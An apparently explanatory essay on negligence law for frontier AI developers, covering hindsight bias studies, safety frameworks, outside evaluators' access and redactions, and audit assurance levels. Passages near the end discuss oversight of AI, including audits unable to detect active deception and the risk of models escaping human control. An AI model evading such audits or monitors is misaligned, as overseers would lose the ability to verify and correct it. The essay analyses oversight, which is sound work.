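The plaintiffs must also persuade the judge that the interference with the public is unreasonable, which in California means weighing the harm against the social value of what the companies do. This is the problem Johnson described, because the harm is an uncertain chance of an immense loss, while the benefits are large and visible. Even if the plaintiffs win that argument, the judge will have to decide what "more capable" means, because a new model might be better at medicine and worse at hacking than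 the model it replaces.

According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled as of 13 November, and there has been no sign of a ruling since. Coverage a few days later, such as *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026), reported no further steps in the case.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September the state made a narrower request, asking the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reported in November that the motion was still pending. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

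Florida's request would be the easiest of these for a judge to grant and enforce, because the judge would not have to predict whether the next model will be catastrophic or decide when a model is aligned. An order for outside oversight would also make a safety argument less likely to be wrong, if the overseers could see the evidence and were willing to say no.

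## How does knowing the outcome distort the judgment of an assessment?

Jurors in the network case will know about the $10 billion attack before they hear about the 100 failed trials, just as the Japanese judges knew that the Fukushima plant had flooded. Under negligence law, they must judge the developer by what it knew, or should have known, on the day of release. Psychologists have found that people do this badly, making two separate mistakes.

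Hindsight bias makes the harm look more predictable than it was. A juror who knows that an attack happened may think the developer should have estimated its probability at 5%, when a careful person at the time would have said 0.1%. Outcome bias makes the decision look worse even if the juror has the right probability. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes an experiment in which everyone read that 8% of patients die from a certain heart operation. People who learned that the operation had succeeded rated the surgeon's decision to operate more highly than people who learned that it had failed. A written record of the probability might therefore correct hindsight bias but not outcome bias.

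### The flood experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias on 76 Stanford undergraduates with an invented negligence case. A city had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay someone to operate it in winter. Without an operator to raise the bridge, ice or debris could collect under it and flood the riverbank. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million. Under Judge Hand's formula, the city should hire an operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was more than 10%.

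One group watched a half-hour slide show of a planning hearing held before any flood. The others watched a trial held after one. The city had not hired an operator, and in the first winter a loose barge and ice had dammed the river and flooded a bakery. The same actors gave nearly the same evidence in both versions. The judge told the mock jurors to estimate the probability of a flood from the information available when the city made its decision.

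| Group | Favoured the precaution |
|---|---|
| Before the flood | 24% (6 of 25) |
| After the flood | 58% (15 of 26) |
| After the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 56% (14 of 25) |

Of all the people who knew about the flood, 57% found the city liable, although three-quarters of the first group, who didn't know about it, would have made the same decision as the city. Those who knew also thought a flood had been more likely than the first group did. The judge's warning, which told jurors to imagine how events could have turned out differently, made no clear difference. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the jurors may not have done this exercise. In the studies where the exercise works, people have to state their reasons or write them down.

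The experiment was small, the students did not deliberate, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had the burden of proof. The first group may also have been partly mistaken, since people may underestimate the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet. But a city that took the care most people thought reasonable beforehand would still have lost in court.

This is a bigger problem in the network case, where the extra testing breaks even if it cuts the probability of an attack by only 0.2%. A juror whose estimate of that reduction drifts from 0.1% to 0.3% would reach the opposite verdict, probably without noticing the drift.

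### Judges make the same mistake

Professional training does not seem to prevent hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges, who had one to eight years of trial experience. The judges read a criminal negligence case with or without its outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought the harm was significantly more foreseeable, and they found negligence more often as a result.

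An American study by Reid Hastie and Viscusi, the economist who studied jurors' reactions to corporate risk analysis, compared judges with lay people, using a case about a stretch of railway that federal safety investigators considered dangerous. Some participants decided, before any accident, whether the railway should stop using the track. Others decided whether to award punitive damages after a derailment had spilled detergent into a river and devastated a trout hatchery. *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (Lempert, 1999) reports the results more fully.

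| | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Mock jurors who decided against the railway | 37% | 59% |
| Judges who decided against the railway | 15% | 25% |
| Mock jurors' average estimate of the risk | 37% | 56% |
| Judges' average estimate of the risk | 20% | 36% |

Hastie and Viscusi concluded that judges resist hindsight better than jurors do. Lempert disagrees. Knowing the outcome raised the judges' estimate of the risk by 16 percentage points and the jurors' by 19, a difference that chance could explain. The judges were less inclined than the jurors to decide against the railway in the first place. They were attending a course in law and economics, which may have attracted judges who favour business.

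The study also had a serious flaw. The first group read that most derailments do little damage. The second group was not told this, but read that the railway had already been found negligent. Either difference could have raised the second group's figures without any hindsight bias. Lempert also points out that Exxon, which faced $5 billion in punitive damages over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, had helped fund the research. The flood experiment is better evidence because its two versions were almost identical.

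### An accident is also evidence

Someone who raises their estimate of a risk after an accident may be reasoning well. Suppose that a model's chance of enabling a major attack within a year was either 1% or 10%, and that both were equally likely. Among 1,000 such models, the 500 with the lower risk would lead to 5 attacks on average, and the other 500 would lead to 50. So 50 of the 55 attacks, or about 91%, would come from the high-risk models. A juror who hears about an attack is therefore right to think the risk was probably 10%. A year without an attack would have lowered the chance that the risk was 10% only slightly, from 50% to 48%.

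Lempert gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after a launch in cold weather. Estimates of the danger were probably far more accurate after the explosion than before. He contrasts this with a vaccine that doctors have given 20 million times, with one serious reaction per 50,000 doses. One more reaction should hardly change anyone's estimate of the vaccine's risk. A new AI model is more like the shuttle, because nobody has a long record of what such models do.

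However, a high risk does not prove that the developer was careless. According to Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, a court can infer carelessness from an outcome only if the outcome makes it more likely that the defendant's estimate was wrong, and a wrong estimate makes it more likely that the defendant was unreasonable. Suppose that one in five assessments is careless, and that 3% of releases after a careless assessment lead to an attack, compared with 1% after a careful one. Among 1,000 releases, 6 attacks would follow the 200 careless assessments and 8 would follow the 800 careful ones. An attack therefore raises the chance that the assessment was careless from 20% to 43%, which is evidence of carelessness but not enough to win a civil case.

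A juror can also count the attack twice. Someone who starts the trial believing that companies usually get sued for a good reason has already taken the attack into account, so hearing about it shouldn't make them more suspicious.

The details of the attack are usually better evidence about the developer's care than the fact that it happened. A trick that every evaluator knew at the time of release suggests that the developer tested carelessly, but a trick that someone invented later is almost no evidence either way.

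Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes an important fact more or less probable, but a judge can keep it from a jury if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Wittlin shows that courts have applied these rules inconsistently to evidence of outcomes. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer shot a driver who reached into his coat. Most judges on a federal appeals court thought the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known. The dissenters thought the fact could help the jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin thinks courts should admit such evidence more often.

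A judge can't hide the harm from the jury in a negligence suit, because the plaintiff has to prove it. The lawyers can still argue about what the jury may infer from it.

### How much of this happens in real trials?

Peters doubts that laboratory results justify changing the law in defendants' favour. Real jurors hear far more evidence than participants in an experiment, know that their decision matters and have to defend it to each other. In the few studies of group discussion, groups of three to five people showed slightly less hindsight bias than individuals. But groups also tend to exaggerate the view most of their members started with, so nobody knows how biased a jury of twelve would be.

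He also thinks that other features of the system help defendants. In one study, doctors won 58% of the trials in which their own insurer's consultants had called the case indefensible. In New York, patients made only one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. If most careless doctors never pay anything, some unfairness to those who are sued may bring the pressure on the whole profession closer to the right level, and removing only that unfairness could make things worse.

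Lempert argues that if courts judge the developer of a new technology strictly by what it knew at the time, the developer has a reason not to investigate the risks. He thinks the prospect of a harsh judgment after an accident may counteract the temptation to rush a profitable product to market. Wagner describes the same incentive to stay ignorant as "immunity for ignorance," but her remedy, a minimum duty to test, would address it more fairly than a jury biased by hindsight.

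These arguments apply unevenly to AI. The doctors may have won because jurors sympathised with them, and an AI company can't count on their sympathy. A bank that lost billions of dollars would almost certainly sue if it could identify the model, while the victims of smaller attacks may never learn that the attacker used an AI model. Peters and Lempert are right that the experiments can't show how large the effect is in court. But hindsight probably also affects cases that never reach a jury, because lawyers settle those cases based on what they think a jury would do.

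### Warnings, split trials and custom

The easiest remedy is to warn jurors, and the timing of the warning may matter. For *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) recruited 132 people online and gave each a short summary of one of two cases. In one, a student's prank gave his roommate's grandfather a heart attack. In the other, a supporter who had attended a heated political rally killed two politicians. Half the participants first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of events they know have happened. They estimated the likelihood of harm at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for the others.

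The warning clearly lowered the estimates, but we can't tell whether it lowered them by the right amount, because Conklin did not ask anyone to estimate the likelihood without knowing the outcome. He thinks warnings in earlier studies failed because they came after people had learned the facts. In the flood experiment, the judge gave a first warning before the witnesses spoke, but after telling the jurors about the flood. Real jurors would probably also know the outcome before they were warned, since a $10 billion attack would be in the news long before the trial.

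A defence lawyer may be better than a judge at reducing hindsight bias. Peters describes a 1998 mock trial in which 29% of participants found negligence when they didn't know the outcome and 57% did when they knew it. The 57% fell to 37% when the defence lawyer urged jurors not to be "Monday-morning quarterbacks", people who criticise a decision once they know the result. Making people explain how things could have turned out differently also works well in many experiments. But Conklin notes that it made no difference in a study of practising state judges, and he doubts that a court would let lawyers give jurors this task as a written exercise.

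Courts can also split a trial, so that the jury decides whether the defendant was negligent before it hears about the damage. In a 1963 study that Peters cites, defendants won 56% of split trials and 34% of ordinary ones. In a later simulation, plaintiffs won 62.5% of split trials and 87.5% of ordinary ones, but received more money when they won a split trial. Neither result shows how much of the difference came from removing bias, because a split trial may also remove useful evidence. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports a plaintiffs' lawyer's objection that nobody can tell the story of an accident without mentioning the accident.

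A partial split would suit the network case. The jury could learn how the attack worked before deciding about breach, and learn only afterward that it cost $10 billion. The jury would still need a figure for L, the size of the loss in Hand's formula, and could take one from the developer's own threat model. That figure would be fairer than the actual loss, which may have been unusually large or small.

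Jeffrey Rachlinski, who co-authored the flood experiment, would like courts to rely more on custom where it is trustworthy. An industry's customs exist before the accident, so instead of estimating a probability in hindsight, the jury can ask whether the defendant followed them. According to Peters, at least one court has defended the medical profession's special standard on this ground. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the customs of five competing AI developers are trustworthy. Relying on custom also works less well when customs change every few months, because jurors have to remember which ones applied on the day of release.

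### Why a lower standard may not help

If juries are too harsh, lawmakers could offset this by capping damages or by making developers liable only for gross negligence, a serious departure from reasonable care. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) tests both ideas with a mathematical model of auditors, who may have to compensate investors if they carelessly approve misleading accounts. The same reasoning applies to developers.

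Suppose that an untested model would cause an expected loss of $100 million, and that spending x million dollars on testing reduces this to 100/(1 + x) million. The total cost in millions of dollars is:

x + 100/(1 + x)

This is lowest when x is 9. The developer then spends $9 million and the remaining expected loss is $10 million, for a total of $19 million. If courts judged care accurately and set the standard at $9 million of testing, the developer would spend exactly that and never have to pay damages.

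Suppose that after an attack the court underestimates how much work the developer did. If it overlooks $3 million of testing, the developer must spend $12 million to look careful. It will do so, because if it spent only $9 million it could expect to pay another $10 million in damages, for a total of $19 million. But if the court overlooks $12 million of testing, looking careful costs $21 million, so the developer goes back to spending $9 million and accepts that it will sometimes have to pay damages.

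The table shows what the developer would spend under different rules. The right amount is always $9 million.

| Rule | Court overlooks $3 million | Court overlooks $6 million | Court overlooks $12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard of $9 million | $12 million | $15 million | $9 million |
| Ordinary standard, with damages capped at 49% of the loss | $12 million | $6 million | $6 million |
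| Lower standard of $6 million | $9 million | $12 million | $18 million |
| Stricter standard of $17 million | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million |

The cap always leads to too much testing or too little. The lower standard works in the first column only because it exactly cancels the court's bias, and lawmakers would have to know the size of that bias to set the standard correctly. The stricter standard works because it is so hard to meet that the developer stops trying to meet it, which makes it similar to strict liability.

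Bigus and Georgiou also find that training judges to be less biased can backfire. In the table, reducing the bias from $12 million to $6 million raises spending under the ordinary standard from $9 million, which is the right amount, to $15 million. This happens only if the original bias is extreme. With these figures, the court would have to overlook at least $10 million of testing, so it would treat a proper $9 million evaluation as no evaluation at all. Milder bias seems more likely, and then any reduction helps.

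The stricter standard fails where courts can also award punitive damages, as in the United States. A developer that expects to be found liable then faces damages greater than the actual loss, and spends too much to avoid them. The model also assumes that the defendant can pay in full. A small developer that would be bankrupted by a $10 billion judgment already has something like a liability cap, and may test too little whatever the courts do.

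### Judging an old test by newer methods

Testing methods also improve between a model's release and a trial, so the same model can look far more capable when tested later with better tools, as GPT-4 Turbo did. Suppose the network case reaches trial in 2029. The victims' expert runs the old model with 2029 tools, and it breaks into the test network 60 times out of 100. Jurors may conclude that the developer missed something obvious.

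The new result is good evidence that the model was capable of the attack, but it is evidence of carelessness only if a prudent developer could have got a similar result at the time of release. The expert should therefore repeat the test with only the tools that existed then. Even that isn't quite fair, because an expert who knows how the attack worked also knows which of the old tools to try.

Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had, though Palo Alto University notes that they warn this is impossible in widely publicised cases. For an AI model, hiding the method of attack might be enough. A court could give ten independent evaluators the old model, the old tools and the developer's original budget. If eight of them found the weakness, the developer would have trouble explaining why its own staff did not. If only one did, the failure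 would look more like bad luck. The evaluators' general experience would still be newer than the developer's, so the comparison would remain somewhat harsh on the developer.

If a developer improves its safeguards after an attack, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops plaintiffs from using those improvements to prove negligence. But many courts do not apply that rule to tests and investigations carried out after an accident, so the jury might see the test the developer ran after the attack beside the one it ran before.

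### What a dated forecast would preserve

The developer could make a fair judgment much easier by writing down its forecast before release, with probabilities and reasons. In the network case, the record might contain the following:

- **Event:** within a year of release, someone uses the model in a network attack that causes at least $10 billion of damage.
- **Probability:** 0.3%. The evaluators' separate estimates ranged from 0.1% to 2%.
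- **Evidence:** 100 failed trials on a version without refusals, which leaves open a success rate of up to 3% per attempt.
- **Known gap:** nobody tested many copies of the model working together.
- **Precaution rejected:** another $20 million of testing, which would have removed about a third of the risk.
- **Grounds for reopening the assessment:** a single successful trial, or a new way of drawing out the model's abilities.

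With this record, the jury would not have to reconstruct the developer's estimate after the attack. If the risk was 0.3%, cutting it by a third through extra testing would have saved an expected $10 million, less than the $20 million cost of the testing. But if the evaluator who said 2% was right, it would have saved about $67 million. The trial could then focus on why the company preferred the lower figure. The record would help the victims as much as the developer, since they would know which employee to call as a witness.

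The record would also protect against false memories. People who know an outcome often misremember what they predicted, so an engineer who testifies three years later may, in good faith, overstate how worried they were or how clear their warning was.

Over time, a court could use such forecasts to learn from outcomes without being misled by them. Suppose a developer made 50 independent forecasts of 0.3%, covering ten dangers for each of five models. Even if every forecast was right, there would be a 14% chance of at least one disaster, so one disaster would be weak evidence against the forecasts. The chance of two or more would be only 1%, so a second disaster would be strong evidence that the developer's estimates were too low.

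A dated forecast wouldn't remove outcome bias, and some jurors would be angry that the company put a number on the danger and went ahead with the release. The developer could also write down a low number to protect itself, so the jury should give the number little weight unless the developer recorded how it arrived at it. The developer could file a copy of the forecast with an outside body on the day of release to rule out later changes.

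## When does following a procedure count as taking care?

A developer can write down its forecast, file a copy with an outside body and still release a dangerous model without having thought hard about the danger. Courts therefore have to decide how strongly following a procedure shows that a developer took care. Negligence law seldom treats compliance with a safety rule as proof of care, although a violation can prove carelessness almost by itself.

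### Rules broken and rules kept

The best-known case on breaking a safety law is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920). One night in 1915, William Martin was driving a buggy in New York without the lights that state law required when a car hit and killed him. The trial judge let the jury decide how much the missing lights mattered. On appeal, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that driving without them, with no excuse, was "negligence in itself". Martin's widow lost because a victim whose own carelessness contributed to an accident could then recover nothing.

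Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a law can itself establish negligence. The doctrine applies only if lawmakers wrote the law to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), waves washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens the law required. Their owner lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. The violation must also have caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts often treat such a violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The strength of that evidence varies by state.

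Compliance usually helps a defendant but does not excuse it. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her forearm to gangrene after being injected with an anti-nausea drug. Federal regulators had approved the drug's warning label, but a Vermont jury still found the manufacturer negligent, and the U.S. Supreme Court let the verdict stand.

The difference makes sense because a safety rule is usually a minimum that officials wrote before they knew the details of any case. Suppose a statute required a cyber evaluation before release. A developer that ran no evaluation would violate the statute, but one that ran 100 trials and counted every refusal as a failed attack would comply and still be careless.

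Legislatures can make compliance a complete defence. From 1996 to 2024, Michigan protected drug makers from most injury suits if the federal regulator had approved the drug. Van der Merwe and colleagues urge lawmakers to be careful about doing this for AI, because rules may fall behind the technology and regulators may know much less than the companies.

A safety framework is a different kind of rule because the developer wrote it. Courts often let a jury hear that a company broke its own rules, but those rules don't set the standard of care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that the store's manual showed what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a company may set itself stricter rules than the law requires, and that punishing it for breaking them would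 discourage high standards.

If a strict framework doesn't raise the legal standard of care, by the same principle a developer can't reduce the care it owes to strangers by adopting a lax framework or deleting a promise from an existing one. But if a statute obliges a developer to follow its own framework, the company can change its legal duties by editing the document.

### Where a good process is nearly enough

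In two areas of US law, a court that finds a sound process hardly looks at the decision itself.

The business judgment rule protects company directors whose decisions lose money. Delaware courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. If shareholders can't rebut that presumption, the judge won't ask whether the decision was sensible. But going through a procedure in form only doesn't satisfy the rule. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved a sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a twenty-minute talk by the chairman and without seeing the merger agreement. Although the price was well above the market price, the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves.

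Directors must also try in good faith to set up a system for monitoring serious risks. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, the same court let a shareholder's suit go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety.

The second area is environmental review, where a federal statute requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned the Forest Service's plan to allow a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State, which might harm a large herd of mule deer. A lower court had faulted the agency for not completing a plan to reduce the damage and for not analysing the worst case. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed on both points, holding that the statute "merely prohibits uninformed—rather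 than unwise—agency action". An agency that had properly studied the effects could decide that the benefits of skiing justified the resort even if the whole herd would be lost.

Neither rule suits the victims of a network attack. Shareholders choose the directors, share in the profits from risks that pay off, and can spread their money over many companies. The bank whose network the attacker entered did none of these things. Environmental review produces a public document, and voters can punish officials who ignore it, whereas a developer publishes only a summary of its risk assessment and the public can't vote out its executives.

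The business judgment rule could still protect the developer's directors after an attack. If the $10 billion loss ruined the company and its shareholders sued the directors, a judge would ask only whether the board had informed itself honestly before release. In the bank's case against the company, a jury would also ask whether the release was reasonable, so the company could lose on the same evidence that cleared its directors.

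### When the paperwork replaces the judgment

A procedure can also make a company less careful, because completing it feels like assessing the risk. The Nimrod Review describes how this happened during the safety assessment of a military aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. In the years before the fire, BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence, setting out a structured argument, with evidence, that the aircraft was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review of the accident, reported in 2009 that a competent safety case would have been the best chance to prevent it.

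Most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and they treated the safety case as a way to document this. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the task was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read the reports properly. The Ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards on an inadequate basis. Each organisation could show that it had completed a step, but relied on the others to have examined the aircraft.

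Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for dangers instead of assuming safety. AI developers' assessments have a similar problem. A developer that has safely released a dozen models has a commercial incentive to assume that the next one is safe too, even though it is designed to be more capable.

Courts can make the same mistake as QinetiQ. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues, examined 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Employers had responded to civil rights law by adopting anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Over time, judges increasingly treated these as signs of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In effect, employers had helped define what counted as compliance with the law, which Edelman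 called "legal endogeneity".

Judges deferred most when the plaintiffs had little clout and when the legal theory depended on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly. The many small victims of AI-assisted fraud have little clout, though a large bank has plenty. A developer's diligence is also hard to observe, but the developer can easily show a judge a framework, a safety committee and a 300-page system card. Edelman's evidence comes from another field and ends in 1999, and some grievance procedures surely did reduce discrimination. The evidence still shows that courts don't reliably distinguish procedures that work from those that exist only for show.

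### Four warning signs

The two examples suggest some signs that a developer's process was for show. A judge or jury could assess these signs without understanding the technology, as they could with Johnson's questions about the people behind an assessment, and most of the evidence would come out in discovery.

| Sign | What might reveal it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion came before the tests | A final release date or a signed conclusion that is older than the results | Staff drafted early and would have changed the draft |
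| The threshold moved after the results | Two versions of the framework, with a worrying test in between | The old threshold measured the wrong thing |
| Nobody recorded dissent | Unanimous minutes, but objections in private messages | Colleagues resolved the objections before the meeting |
| Findings never changed a decision | A long run of releases with no delay and no added safeguard | The models really were safe |

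An unbroken run of approvals is stronger evidence of an empty procedure the longer it lasts. Suppose that honest reviewers would object to one release in ten. They would approve 20 in a row about 12% of the time, and 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. Frontier developers make few major releases a year, so a court should also check whether staff ever made smaller decisions such as extending a test or restricting a feature.

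OpenAI's delays to Astra and Anthropic's higher rating of misalignment risk suggest that both companies' processes have some effect on their decisions. But the companies chose to publish these decisions, and a plaintiff would want to see the unpublished ones.

The first sign is harder to judge from outside the company. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about AI automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to publish a revised version. Correcting an argument after criticism is a good use of a reviewer. But if staff replace one argument after another and the conclusion never changes, a jury could reasonably infer that the company chose the conclusion first.

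A result just below a threshold also deserves suspicion. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

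Anthropic did not move the threshold here and was candid in its private estimate, but it left most of the doubt out of the public version. In a claim about misleading statements, that difference could matter more than whether the right number was 1.9 or 2.1.

### Promises the developer can rewrite

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused and careless ones did not. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised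 to publish regular risk reports.

Chris Painter of METR told the magazine that the change was understandable, but he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A more basic criticism is that outsiders should never have given much weight to a promise to stop if the company can drop it when stopping would hurt its business.

The removal matters less to a negligence court than it might seem. Anthropic announced it and gave reasons, which is much better than quietly changing a number after a bad test, and the company still owes strangers the same care as before. Its argument about competitors has limited legal force, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a company can't excuse its own carelessness by pointing to its rivals'. The argument might still help Anthropic contest causation if an attacker could easily have used an equally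 capable rival model.

The revision would matter more if the company had changed the framework after seeing the model's results, to allow a release that the earlier version forbade. A court could then ask what the staff had learned that made the old rule wrong, and the need to avoid a delay would not answer that question. A developer can protect itself by recording its reasons for each change, having someone outside the release team approve it, and reporting how the current model would have fared under the old rule.

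### Whether staff can object

Recorded dissent is useful evidence only if staff feel able to dissent. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak wrote that the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had itself brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and their letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

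The researchers addressed their letter to bodies including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). That group recommended the safeguards for Astra. The researchers warned in the letter that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to protect secrets, and some of what evaluators see could help attackers. But a court might not have to resolve the dispute in a later negligence case. If employees believed, even mistakenly, that speaking candidly to an evaluator could get them fired, then a file without objections is weak evidence that nobody objected. A developer could reduce the problem by stating in writing what staff may tell an evaluator, and by letting them object without going through their managers.

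### What METR could see and publish

An outside evaluator could look for all four warning signs before release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it did this because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. It also says evaluators should be experts and own no shares in the company they evaluate.

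METR had weaker rights in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The terms let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything, and METR's reviewers saw only the internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can still require redactions within categories it defined in advance, and it decides whether something falls within them (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

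METR's first big study under close access shows how much redactions can matter. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and included some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

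A committee of the British Parliament asked for the missing material, and Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December. In the letter, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

A plaintiff might have more success than Parliament in getting the full text. A contract between a developer and its evaluator does not create a legal privilege, so a judge could order them to produce it. Without the full text, an expert who relied on METR's conclusion would have trouble showing that their testimony was based on "sufficient facts or data", as Rule 702 requires.

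Critics doubt that this arrangement can restrain Anthropic at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges doubts that an accountant with such ties could lawfully act as an auditor.

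Gyges is right about authority. METR's conduct so far suggests more independence than its ties do. It said that one Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion, and that another may have missed a crossed threshold. QinetiQ did nothing comparable for the Nimrod. But METR has not yet published a finding that could stop a profitable release, so we don't know whether it would be as frank about one.

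### How much an audit can establish

The word "audit" covers very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much to rely on a particular audit.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Model access through the developer's interface, and some internal information | Yes |
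| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper system access, unredacted safety documents and interviews across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the models' internals, and authority to examine any concern | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough knowledge of systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | No |

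METR's study falls between the first two levels. Like an AAL-2 assessment, it lasted months and included interviews and the private risk report. But it investigated only one question, and according to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

The AAL levels would help a court because they distinguish audits that can find honest mistakes from audits that can also detect deliberate deception. An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 may find errors but is unlikely to catch a developer that is lying, so a certificate at those levels should not protect a company that withheld its worst results.

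Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about one part of it. An auditor might test the public chatbot thoroughly but never see the version with fewer filters that a large customer uses. Or the developer might connect the model to a new tool the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

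Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that auditors have few clear claims to verify because there are not yet settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She fears that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on private judgment. Her objection is strongest for forecasts about misalignment. Even without settled methods, an auditor can notice that a spreadsheet counts refusals as failures, or that a developer reached its conclusion before running its tests.

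### Should passing an audit protect a developer in court?

Fathom argues that courts set the standard of care too late, and that neither judges nor jurors have the expertise to set it well. By the time a case reaches trial, the field may have changed so much that companies can learn little from the verdict about what to do next. Fathom proposes that the government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers against goals that the government sets. Developers could choose whether to take part. A developer that passed would get some protection from liability, such as a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

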